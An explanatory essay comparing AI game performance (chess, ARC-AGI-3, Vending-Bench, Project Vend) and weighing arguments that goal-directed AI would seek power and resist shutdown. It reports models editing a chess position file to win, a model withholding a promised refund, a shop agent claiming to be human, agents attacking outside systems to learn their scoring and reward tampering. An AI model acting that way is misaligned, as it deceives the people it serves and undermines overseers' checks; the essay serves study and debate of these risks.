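*LLM CHESS* (2025) measured models against a chess engine whose levels match ratings on Chess.com. The best model reached a rating of 758, about the level of an average player on the site. Some of the weaker models lost every game because they made too many invalid actions or used too many turns of conversation. The study contrasts these results with models' performance on mathematics and programming tests. For example, OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition on the first attempt.

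Newer models have probably passed 758, judging by the improvement between Gemini generations, but that rating is far below the one for Leela's policy network, which is above 2600 on Lichess without any search. The two sites use different scales, so the comparison is rough, but under the Elo formula a player 1,800 points behind should score about one point in 30,000 games.

Illegal moves account for some of the weakness. *ChessQA* (2025) cites a test in which models must work out the board position from a list of moves, and notes that they make mistakes when the list is long. A model that has lost track of a piece will eventually try to move it from a square where it no longer stands.

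Other moves are counted as illegal only because they are badly written. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts an answer as illegal if it breaks the rules or if the software can't read it as a move. Unreadable moves made up 14.4% of the answers from Claude Opus, 0.67% from GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 0.07% from GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. If a single unreadable move lost the game, a model with Claude Opus's rate would get through 40 moves about 0.2% of the time, and a model with GPT-5's rate at moderate reasoning would do so about 97% of the time. Their match results would differ greatly even if they understood chess equally well.

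A language model's architecture doesn't prevent it from playing well. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained a network based on Meta's language model Llama specifically on chess. The network won 30% of its games against the strongest Stockfish setting in the test, which gave it an estimated rating of 2630. The paper says this is better than about 90% of grandmasters, but the estimate comes from games against an engine rather than people. The same paper cites an estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older general model than those in *LLM CHESS*. The tests and rating scales differ, so this doesn't mean that language models have become worse at chess. A language model's rating is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers presented the game.

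### Unfamiliar games

Chess results partly reflect how much chess was in a model's training data. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to avoid this by using new turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people can solve all of the games. The score takes into account how many actions a model uses compared with people, so a score of 1% doesn't mean that the model solved 1% of the games.

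These are scores on the standard version of the test.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at the March 2026 release, as rescored in April) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% for Astra. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its actions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that it can continue them.

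With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result with the first. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. This is still eight times Sol's score, but comparing 99.9% with 7.8% also credits the new model with gains from better memory software.

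The higher score still means something. In July, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 when it had finished the long role-playing game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the same two memory features tripled the model's score. François Chollet, one of ARC Prize's founders, told The Decoder that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for this test. He accepted that using different settings for different companies might create "a potential parity issue". People also remember their reasoning between moves, so the second harness may be fairer for comparing models with human players, while the first may be fairer for comparing models with each other.

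With the second harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline for each level is the median for people who completed it, so Astra was more efficient than a typical member of the public, but not necessarily more efficient than the best puzzle solvers. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence, because the games are small, their mechanics are predictable and each has a definite goal. EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable work.

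Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model. In December, thezvi named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in the weekly AI newsletter *AI #197*. thezvi thought the new model was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a more intelligent model isn't always better to work with.

### Longer tasks

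METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. It first pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which we can write as

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon refers to the human's time, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

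METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do any two-hour task half the time.

The measurements have become less reliable as models have improved. The version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, only 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A March analysis by METR (2026) also found that correcting errors in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction as small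 as zero or as large as 60%.

Most of the tasks are in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a January note, METR (2026) reported similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a score that software can calculate, so they resemble games more than most jobs do. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

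### Running a shop

A shop has a simple score, its profit, but running one involves suppliers, customers and decisions that take weeks to pay off. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine to stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but lost money in its worst run. Every model had runs that went wrong, often after it misunderstood a delivery date or forgot an order, and the models rarely recovered.

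Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* (2025) extended the task to a simulated year and added suppliers who overcharge. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished a year with about $8,000. This was a much better result, but Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000. Later models may earn more. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance, and it saved money partly by promising a customer a refund that it never sent.

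Anthropic and Andon Labs also let a model run a real shop in Anthropic's office. *Project Vend* (2025) reported that a version of Claude lost about a fifth of its starting $1,000 in the first month. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and for a time claimed to be a person. In a second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools for tracking stock and costs, the shop mostly made money. But when The Wall Street Journal tried a version in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away its stock, including a games console, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

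The newsroom result resembles KataGo's losses to amateurs because in both cases people looked for weaknesses that ordinary customers or opponents had not exposed. The newsroom weakness may be easier to fix, since a shop can have a firm rule against selling below cost. But there are more ways to persuade a model than to build a loop of stones, and a rule that prevents one kind of giveaway may not prevent another.

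### Winning by changing the game

AlphaZero can choose only legal moves, but a language model with access to a computer can do anything the computer allows, including actions the designers of a chess test didn't anticipate. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) at Palisade Research gave each model access to the computer running the game and told it to win against a powerful chess engine, which it had almost no chance of doing by ordinary play.

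OpenAI's o1-preview tried to get around the rules in 45 of 122 games (37%) and succeeded in seven (6%), sometimes by altering the file that recorded the position. DeepSeek's R1 tried in a little over a tenth of its games. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

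This is specification gaming, like the boat that circled for points, but this model had read about chess and could presumably tell that editing the board isn't a legal move. Nobody told the model to win fairly, though, and a person asked to beat an unbeatable program on a computer they controlled might take the task as a puzzle about the computer. The researchers also chose a situation where honest play would fail, so the rates don't measure how often models would do this in ordinary use. The results do show that some models will break an obvious but unstated rule when doing so helps them carry out an instruction, even if nobody suggests it.

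### Expert play and general ability

Stockfish and KataGo are far better than any person at their games but can't do anything else. The Llama network trained on chess also gained its strength from specialised practice, which shows that this pattern isn't limited to programs that use search. A single general-purpose model can write software, prove theorems and manage a vending machine, but the best one in *LLM CHESS* played about as well as an average online amateur who doesn't belong to a club.

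Language models play chess worse than dedicated programs partly because they get less practice. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess and received a score after each, while a language model is trained mostly on text about games that people played. Language models are also worse at search. A chess engine checks millions of positions a second, but a model working only from text has to follow each line of play in words. Neither weakness has much to do with how well a model can debug a program, which helps explain why a chess rating is a poor guide to its other work.

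The second disadvantage shrinks when a model can write and run code. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that allows this. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. It checked the programs' predictions against what happened. In effect, it built a small specialised game-playing program for each game. The people ARC Prize tested had no such tools, so the results measure the model and its software together. A chess test that allowed the model to write and run code would mostly measure whether it could build or find a good engine.

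## The argument from winning games to goal-directed AI

Several writers on AI risk use chess programs to explain why capable AI might come to pursue goals of its own and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. No single author sets the argument out in quite this form, but it has four premises:

1. Training a program to win produces a program that steers towards winning, whatever its opponent does.
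2. The same kind of training works on real tasks that have a score.
3. A system that is good at many such tasks pursues outcomes across all of them.
4. A system that pursues outcomes in the world does better if it keeps its options open and resists interference, so it will tend to do both.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took special care.

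He developed the example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot's utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes, rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it acquires the subgoal of staying plugged in, and nothing in the formula counts against hurting a person who tries to unplug it. It also has a reason to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and tutors, and to break into other computers, because more computing power would improve its play. It would resist a programmer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. In *The basic AI drives in one sentence* (2016), he applied the same reasoning to the robot copying itself and improving its own algorithms.

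Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. He thinks designers can prevent the harm by adding other values to the utility function.

The strength of the drives depends on the goal. Suppose the robot wins five games a day, and its operator wants to unplug it tonight. If resisting has a 10% chance of gaining it another year, resisting is worth an average of 0.1 × 5 × 365, or about 180 wins. But if its goal is only to win the current game, and the operator will wait until that game ends, resisting gains it nothing. To resist, the robot needs a goal with no end point, knowledge that it has a plug, and some way to protect the plug. Chess programs such as AlphaZero have none of these.

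### Playing to win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they write that when the chess program Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, "we'll describe it as 'wanting' to win". *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, explains that the word refers only to behaviour. An AI wants something in this sense if it reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, whether or not it has feelings.

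Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Reasoning this way does produce useful predictions, at least about a chess program. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the book's distinction between hard and easy calls, in which it is hard to predict Stockfish's moves but easy to predict that it will beat you.

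"Whatever its opponent does" is too strong, though. KataGo steers towards winning against professionals but loses to amateurs who use the loop attack.

It is also not obvious that a program trained with a reward will try to get that reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaZero as maximising one signal, the result of the game, and argues that its openings, tactics and habit of playing safe when ahead all came from maximising that signal.

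Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, thinks this way of talking misleads people about what training produces. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he points out that a reward makes the actions that led to it more likely. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising trash and picking it up. The robot hasn't been planning to get the button pressed, so training has no such plans to strengthen. This account fits the CoinRun program, which was rewarded for getting the coin but learned to run to the end of the level.

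The critic gwern disagrees, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner's essay does cover only model-free policy gradient methods, which excludes AlphaZero and MuZero. Turner adds in a footnote that he doesn't expect AlphaZero's kind of search to produce a program that seeks reward for its own sake, and that the share of the program's computation spent on search probably matters most.

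Part of this disagreement is about what "reward" means. AlphaZero searches for moves that lead to a won position, not for ways to make the training software record a win. Omohundro drew the same distinction in a talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A chess robot might keep a register of how many games it has won. If its goal were to maximize that number, it could stop playing and increase the number directly, but changing the register would not help a robot whose goal was to win games.

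Turner's objection therefore leaves most of the first premise intact, because a program can steer towards winning without having reward as its goal. The objection does undermine the assumption that designers can tell what a system's goal is from the reward they chose.

Turner's argument even relies on one of Omohundro's drives. He expects a robot that cares about putting trash away to avoid the reward button once the robot understands what the button does, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead. The chess robot refuses to learn checkers for the same reason.

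In a later essay, Turner withdrew one of his original arguments. He had assumed that a program would have no concept of reward early in training, so training couldn't strengthen reasoning about it. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise unless developers encourage it.

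He also separates reward-seeking from specification gaming. A model that writes the expected answers into a program to pass its tests is doing the task in an unwanted way, but it does not necessarily care about the reward itself. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* tested whether a version of Claude could be led gradually to alter its own reward function, and the model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This supports Turner's prediction, but only for one kind of reward-seeking. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that had attacked outside systems during an evaluation seemed to have done so mainly to find out how they were being scored. They may have cared about the score itself, or only about completing the task.

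### Real tasks with a score

*Reward is enough* goes well beyond games. Silver, Singh and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect many, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery and set up a company. They conclude that even a trivial reward could produce general intelligence if the environment is rich enough. They present this resourcefulness as progress, whereas Omohundro sees danger in much the same behaviour by his chess robot.

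They don't promise that such an agent would learn in a reasonable amount of time. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is almost too vague to mean anything, because its evidence is that existing solutions are consistent with it. The complaint is fair, since if an agent failed to become intelligent, someone could always reply that its environment wasn't rich enough. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue that a single number is a poor way to represent several conflicting objectives, and that training a general AI on one would be unacceptably risky.

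Four years later, two of the same researchers, Silver and Sutton (2025), acknowledged in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents trained on games "did not leap the gap" from simulation to reality, where problems are open-ended and rewards seem ill-defined. They think language models now supply the breadth those agents lacked, and that learning from experience can take those models beyond what people know. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

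For tasks without a proof checker, they propose rewards based on what happens after the agent acts. Someone who rates a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what they already think is good, while someone who eats the cake can report on the result. Similarly, a tutoring system could learn from exam results and a health assistant from heart rate and sleep. A second learning process would use the user's feedback to adjust how these measurements are combined.

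Sceptics doubt that we can learn much about such tasks from games. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that people wrongly place narrow and general intelligence on one continuous scale, so they see each success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. She repeats a comparison with a monkey that seems to make progress towards the moon by climbing a tree.

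Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think chess is unusual because human players left so much room for improvement. In election forecasting, much of the error comes from events that nobody can foresee. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning given everything anyone could know, a perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average squared error of 0.21, while a person who says 60% has an error of 0.22. More intelligence could not reduce the error below 0.21, so it could not produce a lead like Stockfish's over human players.

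Mitchell's objection is somewhat weaker now that developers apply reinforcement learning to models that already handle many kinds of task, instead of having to start from a program that knows only Go. Narayanan and Kapoor's point is stronger, but it concerns how far an AI could outperform people, not whether it pursues outcomes. An agent no better than a person at forecasting could still resist being shut down, though it would presumably be easier to stop.

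The second premise is well supported for tasks like games and formal proofs, where practice is easy to repeat and the score is reliable. For slower tasks, such as running a business, Silver and Sutton's measurements would give the agent feedback sooner, but they could reward something that only resembles long-term success.

### From many tasks to lasting goals

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with general ability will also pursue goals. One of their examples, from *The Road to Wanting* on their book's website, is a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow and inspects the burrow before taking the cricket in. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while she was inside, and the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He repeated this 40 times with the same result. A wasp from another colony stopped inspecting after two or three rounds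 and took the cricket straight in. The first wasp seemed to be following a fixed routine, while the second at least behaved as though she was trying to get the cricket inside.

They make the same comparison between a driver who memorises a list of turns and one who learns the street map. The second driver can reach new destinations and get around a closed road, so training that rewards success on many different journeys should favour something like a map and a way of planning routes. They say that even a little planning helps, so it can develop gradually.

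This is a good reason to expect general systems to plan, and the Sokoban network described earlier shows that planning can develop without anyone programming it. It is a weaker reason to expect them to have lasting goals. A satellite navigation system plans routes, but the driver chooses the destination. A general-purpose AI might similarly take a new goal from each request. Yudkowsky and Soares need a further reason to think that training would produce preferences that persist from one request to the next.

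Coherence arguments start with what goes wrong when an agent's preferences are inconsistent. In Omohundro's example, someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If they will pay $50 for each move to a city they like better, they can spend $150 and end up where they started. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function. Omohundro argued that competitors put pressure on an agent to fix only the inconsistencies they are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI would look for all of them in advance. He concluded that such an AI would act more and more like a perfect utility maximiser.

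Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered this kind of argument in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). If a utility function can depend on everything that happens, then any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises a function that gives the highest value to histories in which it twitches. The traveller may just like driving in circles. Neither loses anything by its own standards, so consistency alone is no reason to expect a robot to try to stop people unplugging it.

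A defender can reply that nobody would train a robot to twitch. Developers reward useful results, and an agent that cares about results does lose by going in circles. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that the agent's goals come from training, and coherence only explains why the agent might pursue them more consistently. KataGo also shows that a program can play at a superhuman level and still be easy to exploit.

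Even if training can produce lasting goals, developers may not need them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposes that very capable AI could consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. A chip-design service would deliver a design and stop. AlphaZero's task is already bounded in this way, since nothing that happens after the game ends affects its reward.

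Drexler's proposal shows that high ability doesn't require a lasting goal, but developers might choose to build one in anyway. Silver and Sutton want agents that work towards a person's health or education for months or years, and customers may well prefer an assistant that needs less supervision. Combining bounded services can also produce a less bounded system. For example, if a company connects its pricing, purchasing and advertising services and adjusts them all according to profit, the whole system may pursue profit even though no single part does.

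Richard Ngo, in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), divides goal-directedness into self-awareness, planning, choosing actions for their consequences, the scale of those consequences, coherence and flexibility. He treats each as a matter of degree, whereas much of this dispute treats goal-directedness as something a system either has or lacks. AlphaZero plans and chooses moves for their consequences, but those consequences are limited to one board, and it has no self-awareness.

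In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace accepts that there is economic pressure to build somewhat goal-directed systems. She doubts that this pressure extends to dangerous degrees of goal-directedness, because a system can be useful while pursuing its goals inconsistently and only in some situations. Her argument shows that evidence for moderate goal-directedness, such as a high score on one of the measures discussed earlier, isn't evidence for the extreme kind. It doesn't show that we are safe, because nobody knows how much goal-directedness is dangerous.

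### Why options are worth having

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Turner, Shah and three others, gives the fourth premise a mathematical form. Suppose an agent can go left and end in state A, or go right and choose to end in B, C or D. We don't know what it values, so we draw a reward for each of the four states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so an agent that picks the best available outcome goes right with probability 3/4.

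In general, if one choice leads to m end states and the other to n, the best end state is among the n with probability n/(m + n). If shutdown is one end state and staying on can lead to 999 others, the probability that shutdown is best is 1 in 1,000.

The paper measures power as, roughly, the best result an agent could achieve from a position, averaged over the rewards it might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 on the left and 0.75 on the right, where the agent can choose the highest of three rewards. Power in this sense is the value of having options, which can come from controlling other people but needn't.

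The theorem doesn't need independent rewards. Take any four different rewards and assign them to the states in all 24 possible ways. The highest falls on the right in 18 of them. This is what the paper means by saying that most reward functions favour keeping options open. The proof does have several other assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
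- The agent's policy is optimal, so it never makes a mistake.
- Rewards depend on states.
- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, so that swapping states makes sense.
- For results about end states, the agent is patient enough that only where it ends up matters.

Small changes to the example show how much these conditions matter. If reaching B, C or D takes one extra step, and the agent halves a reward's value for each step of delay, it goes right only 37.5% of the time when rewards are evenly spread. If B, C and D are three ways of making the same product, their rewards may always be equal, and going right is then better only half the time.

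The most serious limitation is that developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. A developer who rewards an agent for stopping when asked has chosen one of the rare reward functions for which shutdown is best. Training may not produce the goal the developer intended, but the goal it does produce isn't random either. A 2022 follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal play and covered a wider class of decision-makers whose choices depend on an adjustable setting, such as a goal. It still counts settings instead of predicting which ones training will reach.

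The theorem is best read as an explanation of why designers have to aim for systems that stop on request. It can't be used to predict how often trained systems will fail to do so. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner cited the paper as a reason to doubt that maximising an objective is the right way to think about designing safe AI at all.

### The missing off switch

AlphaZero can't resist being switched off because its search contains only board positions and legal moves. Searching for longer would find better chess moves, but not a way to prevent a shutdown. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) makes this objection to Omohundro, arguing that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the space it searches.

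*Chess bots do not have goals* argues that many different utility functions would make a program play to win as long as it can make only legal moves. Very few of them would also make it try to win by acting in the wider world, and training on chess gives no reason to end up with one of those few. Any part of the network devoted to the wider world would be wasted during training. A reply to that post is that people worried about AI expect danger from systems trained on much broader tasks, not from Stockfish.

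Both points seem right. Omohundro gave his robot an understanding of the world and a way to act in it, which real chess programs lack. So neither the success of those programs nor their failure to resist being unplugged is evidence about whether his robot would resist.

The difference matters less for an agent with tools, which may act on the same computer that runs its task and records its score. The models in Palisade's chess study could edit the file that stored the position, and some did. For such an agent, a permission setting or a process that will shut it down may be part of its environment, and possibly an obstacle.

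Silver and Sutton say an experienced agent could learn to work around malfunctioning hardware, which they count as a safety benefit. But an agent that treats every interruption as a malfunction might also work around an operator who has deliberately cut off its access, so its training would have to teach it the difference. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

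They also expect people to correct a bad reward before it does much damage. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would lead to a change in its reward. Omohundro's argument implies that a capable agent would resist this change because it would lead to fewer paperclips. AlphaZero can't settle the question, because if DeepMind rewrote its reward and trained it again, nothing in the program could represent the change, let alone prevent it. Turner says that getting AI to accept correction now seems much easier to him than it did in mid-2022.

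### Results that would separate the views

Turner has said that to prove him wrong about reward, an AI would have to choose a higher reward without doing the task rather than do the task without the reward, more than 70% of the time and in varied situations. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself, and the behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so. A stronger version of the test uses a model trained on no text about AI, since a language model might seek reward only because its training text describes AI systems doing so.

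Shutdown experiments could test Omohundro's argument in a similar way. If an agent resists because shutdown would interfere with its goal, it should resist more the more work it has left, and stop resisting once the work is done. If it is imitating stories about rebellious machines, the amount of work left should matter less than how closely the situation resembles such a story. Drexler's approach predicts that an agent built for a bounded task would let someone switch it off when its time is up, even if it could do more with extra time.

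Researchers could test for lasting goals by giving the same model many unrelated tasks, each with access to more money, computing power or permissions than the task requires. Yudkowsky and Soares's view suggests that more capable models would increasingly collect the surplus and use it for similar purposes across tasks. If models became much better at the tasks but still left the surplus alone, Grace's doubts would look stronger.

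The disagreement about real-world tasks concerns work where results come slowly and depend partly on luck. Silver and Sutton's view implies that agents with enough experience should eventually do much better than experts at some of this work, such as long-term health advice. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect agents' lead over trained people to stay small in areas like election forecasting, even after the agents have had years of practice.
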